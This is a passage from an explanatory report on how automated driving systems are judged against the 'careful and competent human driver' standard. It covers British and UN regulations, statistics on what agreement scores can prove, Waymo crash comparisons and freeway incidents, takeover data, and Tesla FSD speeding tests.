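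The human drivers have a perfect record because the researchers used only near-crashes. This selection probably explains little of the difference, because only three of the original 685 events were crashes. The researchers think the drivers were average or slightly worse as a group, and two-thirds of them were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed American drivers. A careful driver should therefore have braked earlier than they did, rather than half a second later.

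The evidence that the Fuzzy Safety Model is too careful is weaker. The American study found most of its near-crashes by searching for sudden movements such as hard braking. Drivers who saw a cut-in coming and eased off would usually not have appeared in the data, so the model may sometimes have braked when a careful person would have. But the model once braked for a car two lanes away, and in an earlier test by its designers on ordinary German motorway traffic, it often reacted to cars that never left their lane.

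If the modelled driver is too slow, some preventable crashes count as unpreventable, and a system that causes them can still pass. If the modelled driver is too cautious, the system may have to avoid crashes that no human could, a requirement Olleja and colleagues call unnecessarily strict. That doesn't seem to be a safety problem in itself, but a system that copied the caution and braked for every small movement by a car in the next lane would annoy passengers and surprise the driver behind.

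Thirty-eight cut-ins are too few to settle how either model performs in general, and the study didn't cover the regulation's other two situations, in which the car ahead brakes suddenly or changes lane to reveal a slower vehicle. But a driver model shouldn't be assumed to perform well until tests show that it does. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) reports an even worse result for a published model of lane changes. The researchers trained it separately on each of 3,279 human lane changes, then tested it in the same situation. It crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases. That model was meant to predict other drivers, not to serve as a benchmark, but the result shows that a plausible model of driving can fail badly when it is used to drive.

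Even a perfect model of emergency responses would cover only a small part of driving. A driver who tailgates for an hour and then brakes skilfully, for example, is competent but not careful. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* criticises simulated tests for concentrating on collision avoidance.

### What the law asks for

British law uses the same phrase but gives no formula for it. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to write principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make such vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make road safety in Great Britain better than it would be without automated vehicles.

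The government published a draft of the statement in June 2026, in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers, not above it, and describes this as a minimum. Its ten principles cover matters such as obeying traffic laws, keeping control of the vehicle, responding to hazards early and behaving predictably. The consultation closed on 9 September. The statement has no legal force until it goes before Parliament, which should happen in 2027 according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

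The draft has no numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government argues that small early fleets won't produce enough data to show whether a vehicle meets one. Crash rates also differ between types of road, and police records are incomplete in some areas. And the authorities have to decide whether to allow a vehicle before it has much of a crash record.

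In June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle standards forum approved two regulations on automated driving systems, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. The regulations belong to different treaties, so they take effect in different ways, and they were not yet fully in force in early December 2026.

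Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, including Britain and most of Europe. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives those countries six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Global Technical Regulation 26 covers countries in the other treaty, including the United States, but doesn't automatically become law anywhere. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country is expected to start the process of adding some or all of the regulation to its national rules, and can give notice if it decides that it can't.

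Regulation 185 requires an automated system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". It describes this as a general concept, and proposed guidance leaves a lot of room for interpretation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarises the proposal, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the standard. They may use a reference driver, a list of good behaviours or both, and the guidance doesn't rank these approaches.

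### Would an agreement score count as proof?

Neither the British draft nor the UN rules set a minimum level of agreement with human drivers. Regulation 157 sets conditions under which the car must not crash, and a system that avoids the crash in an unusual way still complies. The new UN rules centre on a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, contrasts this approach with a single performance metric.

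The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Manufacturers must also show that they manage safety properly throughout the company, that their test methods are sound, and that they will monitor vehicles and report problems after sale. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the rules rely more on these requirements than on strict pass/fail tests.

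A company could still include an agreement score in its safety case. The score might support a claim that the car behaves predictably, which is one of the British principles. But the British draft sets conditions for any comparison with human drivers, or any data derived from them. The data should come from comparable places and circumstances, and should sufficiently represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

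Those conditions would be hard to meet with most of the benchmarks described so far. A score based on recordings from Boston and Singapore is weak evidence of how a system would handle a roundabout in Leeds. A company using recordings would also need to show that the drivers were paying attention and following the rules, which it can't do with position data alone.

Expert judgement has a clearer route into the British system. The agency that runs driving tests has worked with the vehicle approval agency to adapt its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. They intend to use it first for commercial pilot schemes, and the government expects it to support full authorisation later. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar assessment for lane keeping systems. Its benchmark is a driver good enough to enter the national training programme for driving examiners.

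Such assessments resemble expert ratings, but the examiner watches the system deal with the consequences of its own decisions, which avoids the main weakness of open-loop tests. However, a drive of about an hour will probably contain no emergency, so an examiner would also need simulation to judge the rare cases.

The British government also makes a leap similar to the one from agreement to safety. In *Automated vehicles*, it reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, automated vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers, and the roads will become safer overall. This is plausible but needs testing. In Baughan and Sexton's study of new drivers, the number of minor faults on the driving test was a poor guide to early accidents until the researchers adjusted for how much people drove. Automated vehicles could also do everything on the list well and still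 have a fault that nobody thought to look for. The Act requires the government to monitor the vehicles' performance and report every year.

### Whether the benchmark should be human

Supporters of the human standard point out that "careful and competent" is stricter than "average". Average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so replacing them with vehicles that match a careful driver should reduce crashes. British law also already holds human drivers to this standard, so courts and examiners have some experience of applying it.

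There are also practical arguments against setting a higher standard. Companies that responded to the British government said that nobody had defined a measurable standard above "careful and competent". Other respondents described what a better driver would do, but many of their answers matched earlier descriptions of a careful one. The government also worries that a rule stricter than the UN's would delay vehicles that could already be preventing injuries. How much that delay matters depends on how safe the vehicles are, which has to be established from road data.

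Critics question why an automated system should be allowed the limits of a human driver. In the cut-in above, the fixed-delay driver in Regulation 157 needs a gap of 21 m and closes more than half of it before braking. A system with the same brakes that reacted in 0.35 seconds would need only 13 m. If the human model were the only test, that system could crash at any gap between 13 m and 21 m and still count as careful and competent. Under the annex, automated systems are expected to avoid some crashes classed as unpreventable for a human.

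Several groups want a higher standard for this reason. In comments on draft rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) argues that automated driving should be safer than current driving, as measured by accident data for the same kind of service or area. When the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, consulted on three possible standards, everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In a later government consultation, 56% of respondents supported "competent and careful" and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet even this one.

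Excusing errors that a careful human could make may also have different consequences when the driver is software. Other drivers won't necessarily repeat one person's misjudgment of a gap, but every car running the same software version may repeat the software's misjudgment until the company fixes it. The average number of crashes could be the same in both cases, but the software fault is harder to excuse because it is easier to find and correct.

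A benchmark based only on human drivers can also miss mistakes that people almost never make. Drivers rarely fail to recognise an overturned lorry, so a test built around situations that are difficult for humans might not include one. An automated system that outperforms the modelled driver in every cut-in could still hit an overturned lorry.

Rules can avoid the strongest objections, which are to treating human performance as the most a system must achieve. A regulator can require a system to do at least as well as a careful human driver and also to avoid any crash that its own sensors and brakes allow it to avoid safely. Regulation 157's general clause on avoidable collisions is already a step toward this second requirement. Enforcing it is harder than running a driver model, because someone has to work out what the system could have done.

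## What road data show that agreement scores cannot

At most, an agreement score from Waymo's collection of difficult driving could prove that a system agrees with the raters in all 1,505 test scenes, and no real system comes close to that.

### What a perfect score would prove

A perfect record doesn't mean the failure rate is zero. Suppose the system fails in a share p of all scenes like these, and each scene is an independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n scenes is then (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate that fits a perfect record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

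(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 1,505 scenes, the limit is 3 / 1,505 ≈ 0.2%, or about one failure in 500 scenes.

To turn that into miles, we need to know how often such scenes come up. In the trial search by Xu and colleagues, they made up about 0.0323% of the miles driven. Each scene lasts 20 seconds, so at an average speed of 25 mph:

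Length of one scene: 25 × 20 / 3,600 = 0.139 miles

Distance between scenes: 0.139 / 0.000323 = 430 miles

Distance between failures: 430 × 1,505 / 3 = about 215,000 miles

Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas where it operates have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles. Even a perfect score therefore can't rule out that the system fails more often than people have injury crashes. With a single failure in the 1,505 scenes, the limit would drop to one failure per 136,000 miles.

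These figures are worst cases, not estimates of how the system drives. They also compare failures with crashes, and a failure need not cause a crash. A car that pulls out at the wrong moment may avoid a collision because the other driver brakes. If only one failure in ten injured someone, the limit would be one injury crash per 2.15 million miles, far better than the human average. An open-loop test can't measure what fraction of failures would injure someone.

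Other assumptions make the limit look better than it should. Software tends to repeat a mistake in similar scenes, so the 1,505 scenes are probably not fully independent. If they came in groups of five that a system always passed or failed together, there would be only 301 independent trials, and the limit would be one failure per 43,000 miles. The 25 mph speed is also a guess. At 10 mph, each scene covers less road, so the same share of miles contains more scenes, and the limit falls to one failure per 86,000 miles.

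The scenes also have to represent the rare situations the car will meet. Xu and colleagues found most of their scenes with rules that describe known kinds of trouble, in places where Waymo already drives, so the test may miss kinds that nobody has thought of. The calculation also depends on the system never failing in the other 99.97% of driving, where people have many crashes.

A bigger test would help, but rarer harms require more scenes. The table shows how many scenes a system would have to complete without a failure to rule out various rates, if every failure caused a crash of the kind listed.

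| Rate to rule out | Per million miles | Scenes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers' injury crashes | 3.77 | 1,850 |
| Injury crashes of Waymo's driverless cars | 0.67 | 10,400 |
| Human drivers' serious-injury crashes | 0.21 | 33,200 |

Real systems fail some scenes, and an average score hides how bad those failures are. Ignoring the weighting by scene type, a drop from a perfect 10 to the Rater Feedback Score's floor of 4 in one of 1,505 scenes lowers the average by about 0.004, whether the plan was harmless or deadly. The system could offset that by scoring 0.004 higher in every other scene, perhaps by matching the raters' preferred speed slightly better. About 14 such drops would lower the average by 0.056, the gap between the top two published results.

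### Counting crashes instead

Crash records don't depend on most of these assumptions because they are records of what happened on the road. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes their crash rates next to an estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
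|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The Waymo counts come from crash reports that the company must file with NHTSA, and they include crashes that were someone else's fault. The human rates come from police records and estimates of miles driven. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. The company uses the same methods as in its peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covered 56.7 million miles.

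Police never hear about many minor injuries, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human injury rate to match. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

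The local benchmark matters more than this adjustment. Waymo's injury rate varies fairly little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86, but the human rate is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but about 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance. If the San Francisco benchmark is too high, the 82% reduction is too. However, even in Los Angeles, where the reduction is smallest, it is 65%, and the human rate there would have to be nearly three times too high to erase it.

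The serious-injury result rests on very few crashes. Waymo's figures imply about 3, against an expected 58. A true average as low as 1 or as high as 8 could produce 3 crashes by chance, so the real reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The count of 3 may also be slightly low, because Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get one in time.

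The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has also examined 736 public-road crashes in which automation was engaged. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* estimates that only 22% were serious enough for a police report. Of those more serious crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles, a rate of about 1.3 per million miles. Sorting the crashes took some judgement, but the people who did it don't work for Waymo.

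This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than the people driving on the same streets. It is weaker evidence about how they compare with the careful, competent driver described in legal standards, who is better than average. Waymo would like to compare its cars with its model of an attentive driver, but nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively, so there is no crash rate to use.

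The comparison also misses crashes that a Waymo car causes without touching anything. Police data don't include vehicles that made no contact, so to match them Waymo leaves out crashes in which its own car made none. If a Waymo car brakes strangely and the two vehicles behind it collide, the comparison doesn't count that crash against Waymo, even if the company had to report it to NHTSA.

Front-to-rear crashes may be a sign of the same problem. Waymo's cars had 88 that caused an injury, nearly half of all their injury crashes. That is 48% fewer than the human benchmark, compared with 96% fewer for crashes between vehicles at intersections. A smaller reduction isn't surprising, because a car can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind, but we would also expect one if Waymo's cars sometimes stop when other drivers don't expect it. Waymo's summary doesn't separate crashes in which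 its car hit the vehicle ahead from those in which another vehicle hit its car from behind, so we can't tell which explanation matters more.

Crash data also arrive late. By the rule of three, a fleet must drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that its rate is below the human average, and about 14 million miles without a serious one. Waymo has driven far more than that, but over several years and many versions of its software. A dangerous fault in the newest version would barely affect the total. Waymo treats the data as a check after release, and relies on its safety case to decide whether a new version is ready.

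### Driving into closed lanes

The human benchmark leaves out freeways, where Waymo had its most public trouble in 2026. In June the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars to update their software. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) counts 13 incidents involving construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area during April and May. Waymo kept its driverless cars off freeways for a while, then returned them.

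On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers hold back all the traffic behind them. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that footage shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

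California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November, because the company's cars kept entering construction zones where people were working, despite restrictions and fixes after similar incidents in May. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* quotes a spokesperson as saying the driverless operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety".

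Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It stopped driverless freeway rides in every city that had them. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo announced two more recalls on 20 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) says they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police used hand signals.

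The Route 101 incident would not have raised Waymo's crash rate even if the comparison had covered freeways, because the cars hit nothing. But a competent driver would have stayed out of the closure. Three cars getting through safely is also very weak evidence that such incursions are safe. If one in five ended in a collision, three in a row would still avoid a collision about half the time.

An agreement test could have an advantage here, because it can mark a decision as wrong even when nothing bad follows. Raters would nearly all agree that a car should not drive into a closed lane. The rules Xu and colleagues used to find difficult scenes include road closures for construction and uniformed people directing traffic. But freeway scenes in their collection appear mainly among the cut-ins and intersections, so it may contain few closures like the one on Route 101. As the arithmetic above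 shows, a system could fail several of them with little effect on its average.

Waymo's other defence is its safety record, and Potter notes that in earlier disputes the company cited the 95% and 82% reductions. Those figures are compatible with the DMV's decision, because a fleet can be much safer than human drivers on city streets and still have a fault on freeways that could kill a road worker.

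Some human drivers also enter closed lanes, but without knowing how frequently, nobody can say whether Waymo's cars did it more often per mile. The DMV's case is that the cars kept making the same mistake after the company had tried to fix it. Before it lifts the restriction, the agency wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

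### When a human takes over

Supervised cars produce another kind of record. When the person in the driver's seat doesn't like what the system is doing, they take over, usually within a second or two. Each takeover is a disagreement between the system and a human who is in the car and so has good reason to care about the result.

But a takeover only shows that the human was unhappy or worried. A cautious supervisor takes over when the system would have handled the situation safely, and an inattentive one misses real mistakes. Unnecessary takeovers can easily outnumber necessary ones. Suppose one moment in 100,000 is truly dangerous, and a supervisor steps in at 95% of those moments but also at one harmless moment in 1,000. Only about one in 101 takeovers will have prevented any danger.

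Developers can deal with this by simulating what would have happened without the takeover. Waymo did so in its 2020 report on public-road testing, so some of the collisions in that report were simulated. The result depends on the simulator, especially on how it models other drivers' reactions.

For years, California required companies testing automated vehicles to file public annual disengagement reports, which gave their test mileage and the number of times the system shut off or the test driver took over for safety. People ranked companies by miles per disengagement, although that number depends heavily on where a company tests and what it tells its drivers. A company can raise it without changing its software by testing on quieter streets or asking drivers to wait a little longer before taking over. The reports covered only testing, so they left out commercial driverless service, where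 nobody is at the wheel to take over.

Detailed descriptions of takeovers are more useful than the totals. *100 days behind the wheel of a self-driving car* (Zheng, 2026) describes daily driving in Queensland with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human supervises. In more than 100 days, Zheng and colleagues recorded over 500 events that required them to step in or revealed an important limitation of the system. They never completed a trip without intervening.

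A total of 500 gives all of these events the same weight, although some were clearly dangerous and others were closer to a nuisance. At a railway crossing, the car ahead had stopped, and Zheng braked hard because the Tesla might otherwise have stopped on the tracks. A lesser problem was that the car obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening, when the school was closed. Near one small bridge, the car weaved from side to side almost every time.

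Zheng also found the driving smooth in many situations, with a precision a human would struggle to match. That fits the picture of a system that usually agrees with a good driver but sometimes makes a mistake no experienced driver would make. But the 500 events don't give a failure rate, because they mix takeovers with other limitations and there is no mileage to divide by.

Crash statistics for supervised cars are harder to interpret than those for driverless ones. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved FSD Supervised after more than a year and a half of testing, but stresses that it is driver assistance and the driver must always remain in control. If the system fails to stop at a railway crossing and the driver brakes in time, there is no crash to record. A low crash rate therefore shows that the system and its driver do well together, but not how the system would do alone.

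Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of FSD safety data, compares driving with and without the system on the same class of road. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the situation was, and that these could affect where people use FSD.

The effect could be large. Suppose everyone has 1 crash per million miles in light traffic and 4 in heavy traffic, whether or not FSD is on. If 90% of FSD miles but only half of manual miles are in light traffic, the crash rates are:

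With FSD: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3

Without FSD: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5

FSD would appear to prevent 48% of crashes even if it prevented none. Waymo's driverless cars don't have this problem because nobody inside takes over when traffic gets difficult.

### Watching without driving

In shadow mode, the software runs in a car that a human is driving. It receives the sensor data and decides what it would do, but does not control the car. The company logs the software's choices alongside the human's and reviews the cases where they differ.

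Road data from a large fleet largely solve the problem of rare scenes. If a difficult scene comes up every 430 miles, collecting 10,000 of them takes 4.3 million miles. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 30 miles a day covers that distance in about a day and a half. Nobody has to choose the scenes in advance, so the log can include kinds of trouble that nobody thought to look for.

Shadow mode is still an open-loop test, though, only on live roads, and the "expert" is whoever owns the car.

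This much data is hard to review. If the software and the driver differed once every ten miles, the same fleet would produce 300,000 disagreements a day. Most would be harmless differences in timing or speed, and in some the software would be right and the driver distracted by a phone. Somebody has to decide which disagreements matter, and that raises the earlier questions about raters and automated judges again. The company also misses every scene in which the software and the driver made the same mistake, because only disagreements are flagged.

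Shadow mode is therefore better for finding scenes worth studying than for measuring safety.

### Speeding like everyone else

A system that copies human drivers can also copy their offences. Johanna.be, a Belgian road safety organisation, tested Tesla's FSD around Brussels, and news outlets covered the results in September 2026. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the car exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones on the test. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) gives an average speed of 44 km/h in 55% of the zones.

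The researchers also tested FSD on six cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists. FSD repeatedly tried to overtake them, and the supervising driver had to stop it several times. The car was otherwise fairly courteous and often gave way to pedestrians and cyclists before it had to, so the headline about a homicidal maniac overstates what the researchers found.

Plenty of human drivers would also drive at 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. Johanna.be compared the car with the speed limit, not with other traffic, so its results don't show whether FSD speeds more than Belgians do. But an agreement score can penalize a system for obeying the limit. If a recorded driver goes through the zone at a steady 44 km/h, a system that plans the same speed has a displacement error of zero, while one that keeps to 30 km/h is 19 m behind after five seconds and scores worse.

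Other kinds of agreement score differ in how they treat the two systems. Waymo's raters should deduct two points for breaking the law, so an otherwise perfect speeding plan would score 8 out of 10 if they noticed the limit. The rule-based EPDMS has no term for the speed limit. The British government's draft asks for a reference based on law-abiding drivers, which would count the speeding as a disagreement.

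That last approach seems right for safety, because the extra speed matters a great deal in an emergency. Suppose a child steps out, and both cars take one second to react and then brake at 7 m/s². The car doing 30 km/h stops in 13.3 m. After the same distance, the car that was doing 44 km/h has barely started to brake and is still moving at about 42 km/h.

A car that drives much more slowly than the traffic around it is harder to predict and may encourage risky overtaking, which might justify keeping up with motorway traffic slightly above the limit. This argument is much less convincing in a 30 km/h zone, where the limit exists to protect pedestrians and cyclists.

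FSD's speeding may also have had a different cause from human speeding. According to Landymore, the car displayed the wrong limit in 90% of the zones, and would continue at 50 km/h moments after correctly recognising a 30 km/h sign. It showed the right limit in none of the six cycle streets. A human who drives at 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone usually knows the limit and has decided to ignore it, and may well slow down outside a school, whereas a car that has the wrong limit has no such reason to slow down.

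An agreement score compares only speeds and positions, so it would treat the human and the car as making the same choice, even if the car's speeding needed a different remedy. If the system had learned to speed from its human examples, Tesla could train it on more law-abiding drivers. If it loses track of the limit after reading a sign, better examples may not help, and Tesla would have to fix how the car keeps track of the limit.
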